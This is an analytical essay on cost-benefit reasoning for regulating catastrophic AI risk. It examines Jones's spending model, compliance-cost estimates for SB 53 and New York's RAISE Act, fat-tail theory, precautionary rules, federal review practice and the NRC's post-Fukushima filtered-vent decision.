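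The case for an expensive duty therefore depends on harms far above the legal threshold. Suppose a $1.5 billion failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, a failure that kills a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the duty makes both a tenth less likely. Reducing the risk of the smaller failure is worth $3 million a year, and reducing the risk of the larger one is worth $100 million. The duty just about pays for itself, but nearly all of the benefit comes from an event we would expect once in 10,000 years. The case for a cheaper duty depends less on extreme events. A duty that cost $5 million a year would break even if it lowered the annual chance of the $1.5 billion failure by a third of a percentage point.

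### Jones's model of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. Jones uses the Covid-19 figure only to show that people will pay a lot to avoid dying, and does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

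In Jones's model, the best level of spending depends on three factors:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure, so 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Jones sets the risk at a 1% chance of extinction over the next two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of about $56,000, or roughly 180.

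0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On this rough calculation, it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

The first safety projects are likely to achieve more than later ones, and the full model in Jones's March 2025 draft allows for this. In its baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it to 0.75%. With no weight given to future generations, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson, 2026), so the United States would spend about $4.9 trillion a year.

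| Change to the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5 |

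Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, spending could remove anywhere from none to all of it, and a life was valued at $5 million to $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of simulations and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations where it was best to spend nothing fell to 13%. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the probability that safety spending is worthwhile.

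Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth in the baseline case. That falls to 30 cents' worth if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or to 60 cents' worth if spending is five times less effective.

This model seems to contain a mistake, however. By the draft's own figures, people would give up 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so people would be paying more for part of the reduction than all of it is worth to them. The model treats the decade as a single period and appears to compare spending measured in decades of income with a value of life measured in years of consumption, which overstates the benefit of each dollar about tenfold. With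 that corrected, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 30 or 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same equations, and the average of about 8% appears again in Gilson's interview from January 2026.

The model's basic reasoning still holds. Someone whose life is worth $10 million by the usual measure would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Whether a given effort is worthwhile depends on how cheaply it reduces the risk. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. If the risk were 5% rather than 1%, the same spending would produce a reduction worth $125,000. The 5% figure is the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that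 Jones cites. A preparedness duty would cost far less, at $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. To be worth that to 330 million Americans, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 3.3 million.

### Counting only people alive today

Some philosophers argue that reducing the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice, because extinction would prevent the lives of enormous numbers of future people. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot act on this argument, because it would require sacrifices that most voters would reject. They use the ordinary cost-benefit test instead and find that it already supports spending much more on reducing the risk than governments do now.

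They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over that decade. The value to Americans follows in four steps:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
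2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, is the value to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose a low value of life and a high discount rate. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. With the original low value of life and high discount rate, the package would still break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one decade out of 1,600.

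But only a little of this package concerns AI. The items in Shulman and Thornley's breakdown total about $320 billion, with about $300 billion for pandemics and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The pandemic spending could also pass the test without guessing about unprecedented events. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and one estimate puts the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. AI catastrophes have no comparable record. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from zero to nearly 100%.

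### What compliance costs

The illustrative $100 million is probably too high for the paperwork under the current state laws. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the work it would create for a frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost a developer between $214,000 and $562,000. According to the think tank interface, the EU's Code of Practice was written in the expectation that its safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If the New York law covered ten, they would pay at most about $5.6 million between them in the first year.

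Rinehart, a critic of the bill, takes the wide range as a sign that the bill's costs are unpredictable, but it may also mean that the chatbots were guessing. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), legislators have since lowered the penalties and added the revenue threshold, so the estimate doesn't apply to the final version.

Official figures are not much better. For SB 53, the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) expected the state's Department of Justice to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and left out developers' own costs. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, describes a proposed federal reporting rule that officials thought would take 5,000 hours a year across the industry, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Three trade associations replied that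 this was far too low. Rinehart also asked AI models, and one estimated 280 hours per company and another 1,140. Rinehart concludes that officials tend to underestimate, but comparing estimates with each other can't show which is right.

Estimates for Europe appear to conflict even more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a general-purpose model, while *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. Both could be right, because much of the cost is fixed. The Future Society allows €360,000 for documents and quality management, which would be 18% of a €2 million project but only 0.02% of a €2 billion one. Its total for the largest models is about €1.4 million each. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which may have favoured a low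 estimate, and it analysed a draft of the law. However, it used the most demanding draft and San Francisco salaries, both of which would raise the estimate.

Companies' strongest complaints are about legal risk, which an estimate of hours leaves out. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code because of "legal uncertainties" and because it thought the Code went beyond the AI Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reports that the trade association CCIA called the Code a "disproportionate burden".

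Legal risk was also the main issue in the fight over SB 1047, the tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The consultancy Encina Advisors (2024) predicted that the bill would cause substantial parts of the state's AI industry to close or leave, because companies would not know what they might be liable for. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, publicised this prediction in CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). We can't use SB 53 to test the prediction because SB 1047 was stricter. It would have required annual audits and a full shutdown capability before training began, with fines of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeated violations. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a company moved to Texas, California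 would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the country as a whole would lose much less.

### Delay, small firms and China

A duty that delays new models could cost far more than the paperwork. If a model would earn $10 billion a year, a two-week delay postpones about $385 million of revenue. The loss to society is smaller, because customers can keep using the old model or buy from a competitor. But if AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, a one-month delay in that benefit would lead to about 8,300 more deaths, a loss of $83 billion at $10 million per life. To justify such a delay, a duty would have to lower the chance of a million-death catastrophe by 0.83 percentage points.

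Jones's August 2025 slides describe an earlier paper on what one-off risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. According to the paper, fairly risk-averse people should accept 2% at most, because extra wealth adds less and less to a comfortable life. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people should accept about 25%, because it makes little difference to them whether they die from AI or from cancer. In Growiec and Prettner's model, by contrast, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop AI that could do every job, unless the risk of extinction could fall to zero. This changes only if people's wellbeing can rise without limit as they get richer.

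These are strong arguments against long delays, but they count against a preparedness duty only if it causes such delays. SB 53 doesn't make developers wait for approval, and a company can write and rehearse a shutdown plan while its model is still training. The objection would apply more strongly to an approval requirement, or to a rule that stopped releases until a developer passed a difficult test.

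Safety research can also take computing power away from other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing for making models more capable, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. A regulator who wants more safety research can take the computing from customers, who lose services now, or from capability research, which delays better models. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if the laboratory could turn its research computers over to them as soon as the research was finished, because delaying the research would then postpone a large gain. If the computers couldn't easily serve customers, it would make sense to take some computing from capability research too. In one scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services over a year and a half, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%.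 Gan says these percentages come from judgements about the risk, not from data.

Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. According to The Future Society's figures, compliance takes a share of investment about 19 times larger for the smallest models it considers than for the largest. California's legislators responded to this worry by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53. They later raised it to $500 million and dropped the audit requirement, according to the California State Assembly. *SB 53 FAQs* adds that a training run large enough to be covered would cost tens of millions of dollars, which an early-stage start-up couldn't afford anyway. The objection about small firms is stronger in the EU, where the rules have no revenue threshold.

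The objection about China is that Chinese companies may overtake American ones if the American ones slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, writes that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author reply in the same paper that people who favour racing underestimate its dangers, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect cooperation between countries. We can judge a preparedness duty without settling that dispute. A delay of several months might decide which country leads in AI, but a few million dollars of paperwork will not. In Gan's model, taking computing power away from customers doesn't slow capability research at all. However, Gan assumes that the laboratory's computing power grows at a fixed rate, and in practice a company with fewer paying customers would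 have less money for chips.

### From reducing a risk to judging a rule

Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, show that reducing the risk of a catastrophe is worth a great deal, but not that any particular law reduces it. Both calculations assume how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk, without measuring the results of actual spending, and their assumptions differ widely. In Jones's baseline case, $400 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum would lower the chance of the catastrophe they consider by 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. Some of the difference is reasonable, because their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

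The benefits of a disclosure law are even harder to estimate. When concerns were raised about the burden of SB 53, the office of its author, state senator Scott Wiener, pointed out that the bill wrote into law safety commitments developers had already made, naming Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good reason to expect low costs, but it also suggests low benefits. If a company would have tested its models and written its plans anyway, the law prevents only the failures that would have resulted from the company breaking its commitments.

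That could still be valuable if companies are likely to break their word. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, told critics that it would stop any company from having a financial reason to "cut corners or abandon its safety plan" (quoted by Rinehart). *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about this. In its model, once the market is large enough, competing developers keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching the goal. Firms in that position could easily drop a voluntary promise. Rinehart doubts that rules about models are the right remedy, because a terrorist's main obstacle is getting hold of dangerous materials, and companies are already adding filters and monitoring outside the model. The point about materials applies to weapons, but not to an AI agent that breaks into computer networks.

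A regulator can make its assumptions explicit by breaking a duty's effect into parts. Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. Suppose also that 80% of these catastrophes would involve a developer the duty covers, that in 25% of those cases the duty would have given the developer a relevant capability it otherwise lacked, and that the capability would then work 20% of the time.

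80% × 25% × 20% = 4%

The duty would prevent 4% of the catastrophes, a benefit worth $40 million a year. It would fail the test at a cost of $100 million and pass easily at $5 million. If the capability worked 50% of the time, the benefit would rise to $100 million. The regulator could learn about the 25% by checking what developers had in place before the law. Drills could help show whether 20% or 50% is closer to the truth, but the 1 in 10,000 would still be a judgement.

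## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The regulator in the last example could check most of its figures, but it had to guess that AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Suppose it asks for advice and receives two models, the first with a yearly chance of 1 in a million and the second with a yearly chance of 1 in 100. The regulator finds the first model far more convincing, so it gives it 90% credence and the second 10%.

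90% × 1/1,000,000 + 10% × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

The average is about one in a thousand, and 99.9% of it comes from the model the regulator trusts less. If the reassuring model were wrong by a factor of ten, the average would change by less than 1%.

The table applies this to the duty from the last section, which costs $100 million a year and prevents 4% of these catastrophes. Each catastrophe counts as a loss of $10 trillion.

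| Credence in the alarming model | Average yearly risk | Yearly benefit of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $400 million |
| 2.5% | 1 in 4,000 | $100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $40 million |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | $400,000 |

The duty passes the cost-benefit test if the alarming model deserves more than 2.5% credence and fails below that. Hardly anyone could claim to know their own credence that precisely.

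### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Averaging over models also changes the shape of the risk. Human heights have a thin tail, meaning extreme values are so rare that they barely affect the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, extremes are common enough to matter a great deal. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives the example of American share prices. If monthly changes since 1871 had followed a bell curve, the largest rise would have been around 16%, but it was 50%.

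Suppose that AI losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Then losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the yearly average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and so does each tenfold band above that. The average keeps growing as larger bands are included, up to the largest loss possible. If losses ten times as large were 100 times as rare, the largest ones would add little to the average. We can't learn from small accidents which pattern holds for large ones.

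Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a more extreme result and called it the "dismal theorem". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. With a common assumption about risk aversion, halving people's consumption makes the next unit worth four times as much to them, and a 99% fall makes it worth 10,000 times as much.
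2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes are spread. We have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which include few catastrophes or none.
3. Several different spreads fit the data. Averaging over them produces a fat tail, even if the tail would be thin for any one known spread.
4. As we consider worse and worse disasters, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises.
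5. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has today to secure it.

The third step is the two-model example again, with a continuous range of models instead of two.

An infinite answer looks like a mistake, and Weitzman expected readers to remove it by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum. But then the answer depends on the minimum. If the floor is 1% of today's consumption, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to people at the floor as it is to people today. If the floor is 0.1%, it is worth a million times as much. A 1 in 100,000 chance of ending up at the floor would therefore add 0.1 times a unit's value today to the expected value of a future unit if the floor is 1%, and 10 times if it is 0.1%. We have no good way to choose between these floors. More data helps once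 we have fixed the floor, but no finite amount of data makes the choice of floor irrelevant.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs unusually strong conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with those preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20, and no real society behaves like that.

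The tail also has to be fat enough for society's expected loss to be infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, this requires a standard measure of risk aversion to be at least one more than the tail's exponent, which is lower for fatter tails. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the very worst, so risk aversion would have to be at least 5.2 or 3.4, respectively, compared with the 2 in Weitzman's own example. These estimates are useful evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about AI, because every country in the data had neighbours that could trade with it or send aid, and a global catastrophe would leave no such neighbours.

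Nordhaus's most useful point for a regulator is that the theorem does not model policies. An asteroid too large to deflect can account for most of the expected loss without affecting what anyone should do. Likewise, the possibility that AI kills everyone supports a shutdown drill only if the drill makes that outcome less likely. If a drill would stop a runaway cyberattack but not a system clever enough to have already copied itself elsewhere, the worst case shouldn't count in the drill's favour.

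In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) also suggests checking whether a decision changes as the analysis includes more extreme events. An official writing a building code might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and 10,000. If the required distance from the fault soon stops growing, the tail's exact shape doesn't matter. An AI regulator could likewise cap the losses in its analysis at $1 trillion, then $10 trillion, then $100 trillion, and see whether its decision changes. Nordhaus concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

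### Several catastrophes at once

These calculations treat one danger as if it were the only one. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why that can give the wrong answer. In its simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption unless prevented. People would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent one of them if it were the only threat. If they faced both, they would give up 40% to prevent one, because they would expect to be poorer and so value what they had left more. They would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% you get by adding the amounts for preventing each one separately.

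Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would give up 40% to prevent either catastrophe. Yet they do best by preventing only one. After paying for the first project, they would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the second catastrophe, which is less than the 35% it costs.

Martin and Pindyck then apply a fuller model to seven dangers: pandemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They find that preventing each one on its own is worth more than it costs, but that society should not prevent all seven. If society is moderately risk-averse, it should ignore climate change and earthquakes. If it is highly risk-averse, it should prevent climate change but ignore bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that many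 of the inputs are rough guesses, so these lists aren't recommendations.

This matters for very large programmes, such as the AI safety spending of several per cent of GDP that Jones's model suggested. A $100 million duty costs about 0.0003% of American GDP, and the ordinary test works well for a project that small. The problem would return only if governments imposed a great many small duties whose costs added up.

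### Estimating anyway

Phillips-Robins argues that regulators should put numbers on catastrophic risks however uncertain they are. The argument has three premises:

1. A regulator has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices.
2. Every choice is a bet about probabilities. Commuters may say that nobody can know the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they would stay at home if they thought it was high.
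3. People can criticise and improve an estimate that they can see. They can't do that with one hidden inside a decision.

The second premise is the most controversial. Economists use the term deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, for cases where we can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that people's choices reveal probabilities of a sort, as the choices of his two Labradors would, but doubts that these probabilities are worth much. In one example, an urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one, but you don't know how many there are of each. Whether you play may reveal your attitude, but not the mix of balls in the urn.

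Sunstein is right that the regulator's 10% may be little better than a guess. But Phillips-Robins's argument requires only that a stated guess be better than an unstated one. In the two-model example, stating the numbers at least makes it clear that the regulator and its critics disagree about whether the alarming model deserves 2.5% credence. Phillips-Robins also doesn't want the numbers alone to settle the matter. When a rule's benefits come mainly from small probabilities of enormous losses, the agency should also be able to explain in ordinary language why the rule would help.

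Quantification can miss the importance of irreversible harm. An analyst who counts only deaths and dollars treats recoverable and irreversible disasters as if they differed only in size. The remedy is to include the value of keeping options open, but that requires another uncertain estimate.

### Taking precautions against the worst case

The precautionary principle lets regulators act without a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. Under its strong form, they should restrict an activity unless its promoters can show that it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this version because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, AI might help someone make a pathogen or help find the cure for one, so allowing it and banning it both carry a risk of mass death.

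In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) does support a narrower rule for catastrophes and gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits, and some probabilities are unknown.

The later article works out when to apply a rule called maximin, which tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should obviously take the second. Following John Rawls, Gardiner thinks the rule makes sense under certain conditions:

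- nobody can give reliable probabilities;
- the worst outcome is one that people could hardly accept;
- they would lose little that they care about by avoiding it;
- the threat is realistic.

Sunstein thinks the third condition is rarely met exactly, so he would have regulators ask roughly how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would give up to avoid it. Suppose a new technology could bring benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown odds. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, which would be silly. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but he allows exceptions.

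This reasoning supports a cheap preparedness duty and opposes a ban on AI. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Rehearsing a shutdown takes only some staff time. His rule is useful even for cheap duties, because companies oppose them on the grounds that nobody has shown the danger is real, and the rule gives a regulator a reason to act before anyone can show it. The rule helps much less with a costly measure such as a one-month delay to new models, where lives may be at stake on both sides.

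Phillips-Robins points out a more basic problem with maximin. No available policy rules out a pandemic, so a strict follower of maximin has no reason to prefer one pandemic policy to another. Such a person would also have no reason to favor a duty that prevents 4% of AI catastrophes, because the worst case is as bad with the duty as without it. To give the duty any credit, we have to consider how likely the worst case is, which means estimating probabilities again.

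### Waiting to learn more

An alternative is to postpone the decision until the evidence improves. This makes sense if better evidence will arrive before the harm does and if waiting is easier to undo than acting. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* makes this case about the climate, using Nordhaus's work to argue that temperatures rise slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Even when Nordhaus set the physical and economic inputs of his climate model to extreme values, humanity had 80 years to eliminate its emissions.

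AI developers release new models every few months, so nobody should count on having 80 years. The accident record will not help much either. In the two-model example, the regulator would need about 146 years without a catastrophe to lower its credence in the alarming model from 10% to 2.5%. Near misses, experiments and drills provide evidence much sooner, but a regulator may need a preparedness duty to obtain it.

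Whether to wait also depends on when the costs fall. Suppose research will show for certain within two years which model is right. Waiting would save $200 million in compliance costs but give up about $800 million in expected benefits, so it would be better to start the duty now and repeal it if the reassuring model is right. But suppose the duty instead required a single payment of $5 billion for a facility with no other use. Waiting would then give a 90% chance of never having to pay, which saves $4.5 billion on average, far more than the $800 million given up.

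The case for waiting is weaker when harm is irreversible, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread across the internet. But some regulations are hard to reverse too, since firms that have paid to comply may want future competitors to pay as well. A duty that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce this problem.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Some physicists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a lump of matter that could crush the whole Earth into a dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, perhaps governments should have banned accelerators even at such low odds. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's Mugging. Anyone who can describe a sufficiently terrible outcome seems able to demand any precaution, since nobody can prove that the outcome is impossible.

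This reasoning is harder to reject altogether than it looks. Most people would swap a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving far more. If we repeat the swap often enough, we end up with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people. Phillips-Robins points out that someone who refuses the final gamble has to say which swap was the mistake.

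The best answer is that larger claims deserve more suspicion. If a stranger says that a rule will save a million lives, we might give the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, so the rule would save 1,000 lives on average. If the stranger then says a billion lives, we might lower the chance to 1 in 10 billion, so the rule would save only a tenth of a life on average, even though the claim is a thousand times larger. Phillips-Robins describes statistical models in which a larger claim makes a rule less attractive because the estimates behind the largest claims are also the least reliable.

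A finite price on extinction also limits the problem. The judge Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that price, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth $600,000, which would not pay for much.

Precautionary rules have a similar defence, since Gardiner's last condition excludes unrealistic threats. But a regulator must then decide how improbable a threat must be to count as unrealistic, and Phillips-Robins objects that this requires numbers again. People who prefer to wait can ignore the threat of a strangelet, but they would have done so even if it had been real. If the physicists' calculations had turned out to be wrong, nobody could have revised the decision in the microsecond that followed, as Reason's article notes.

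The objection is weak against the duty in the two-model example, where the alarming model has 10% credence and a yearly risk of one in a hundred. People often buy insurance against less likely events. The objection would be stronger if the case for a duty relied on a one in a billion chance that AI would destroy every future civilisation.

### What American agencies do

American federal agencies judge most major rules under Circular A-4, a guide from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version tells an agency to set out the probabilities formally when a rule would have effects of more than $1 billion a year, and it recommends break-even analysis when important benefits are hard to measure. It also suggests that an agency that lacks data might defer its decision, but warns, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that delay "will also have costs". In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed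 adding guidance on catastrophic risks, including fat tails and the need to argue in words as well as numbers.

The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. The revision allowed more room for risk aversion and replaced the standard discount rates of 3% and 7% with a rate of 2%. The lower rate matters more for distant disasters. Preventing a $1 trillion loss 50 years from now is worth $34 billion today at 7%, $228 billion at 3% and $372 billion at 2%. For an AI disaster five years away, the present value at 7% is only about a fifth lower than at 2%. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text.

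Neither version applies to Congress or the states, so California did not have to put SB 53 through this test. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would normally have to put any rules issued under the Act through the test.

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the method matters less than when agencies use it. The White House's regulatory office reviews rules that agencies have already decided to propose, so it is good at stopping bad rules. But the most consequential decision about a catastrophic risk is usually to do nothing, and nobody has to write a cost-benefit analysis of that. Livermore proposes that the office lead a separate review of catastrophic risks, consult the public, and identify measures that would pass a cost-benefit test if someone proposed them. The office did something similar under George W. Bush, when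 it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to act on neglected problems. Livermore warns that the office would need more money and staff to do this.

Congress took a step in this direction in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess threats including AI. An assessment can draw attention to a risk, but no agency has to issue a rule in response.

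### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to make this kind of decision after March 11, 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Under its backfit rule, the commission can generally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the change would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. But the commission doesn't have to consider cost if it decides the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public.

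In March 2012, the commission ordered every American nuclear plant to prepare to keep its reactors and spent fuel cool during a long loss of normal power. Plants bought portable pumps, generators and hoses and stored them where a flood or an earthquake should not destroy them. The industry also opened depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can send more equipment to any plant within about 24 hours. The commission classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to pass the cost test.

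Filtered vents did have to pass it. Thirty-one American reactors had containment buildings similar to those at Fukushima, which are small and fill quickly with steam and hydrogen in an accident. Operators may have to release the gas to stop the building from bursting, and a filter would trap most of the radioactive particles. In November 2012, the commission's staff recommended requiring filters, at roughly $15 million per reactor, or about $465 million in all.

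The staff conceded that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost. A rough calculation shows why. If a reactor has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a meltdown each year and runs for another 25 years, its chance of ever melting down is about 1 in 2,000. A $15 million filter would then have to prevent $30 billion of harm in a meltdown to break even. Harm on that scale is plausible. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the total cost of Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion. But estimates of harm based on radiation doses are usually far below $30 billion.

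The staff therefore relied on arguments they could not express in dollars. Containment is the last barrier between a melted core and the public, and it should work even if the calculations about the other barriers are wrong. Operators may be less reluctant to vent in time if they know the gas will be filtered. Estimates of how a severe accident would unfold are very uncertain, particularly when an earthquake or flood damages several reactors at once. Several European countries had already installed filters.

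These are good reasons to want a filter, but we can't use them to decide how much to pay for one, because they would have supported filters at $150 million each just as well. In March 2013, a majority of the five commissioners declined to order filters. They instead required a cheaper improvement, vents that would keep working during a meltdown, and told the staff to study filtering further as part of a possible new rule. They also asked the staff for a paper on how far the agency should rely on qualitative arguments in future. In August 2015, the commission abandoned the rule.

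In January 2019, the commissioners voted 3–2 to make the 2012 order on emergency equipment a permanent regulation, but the majority removed a requirement proposed by the staff. Plants would have had to show that their emergency plans could cope with the larger floods and earthquakes found in studies after Fukushima. Commissioners Jeffrey Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran had a strong case, because equipment stored for use after an extreme flood is little use if the flood reaches it. The majority thought the agency could deal with individual plants where necessary.

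Both measures addressed the same kind of accident, with the same poorly known probability. The difference was that the commission had to apply its cost test to only one of them. Legislators writing an AI law could decide openly when to require such a test. They could list a few basic capabilities that every frontier developer must have regardless of the estimated risk, and require a cost-benefit case for anything more expensive.

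### Estimating losses from invented scenarios

A regulator can also try to improve its estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, American insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb in Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium, and the instructions specify the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction.

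Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI:

1. A team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who acts, what fails and what could have prevented it.
2. Insurance underwriters who did not write the account estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The team multiplies frequency by damage and adds the result to the totals for earlier scenarios and for accidents that have actually happened.
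4. The team publishes the scenario and the new total, then starts on another.

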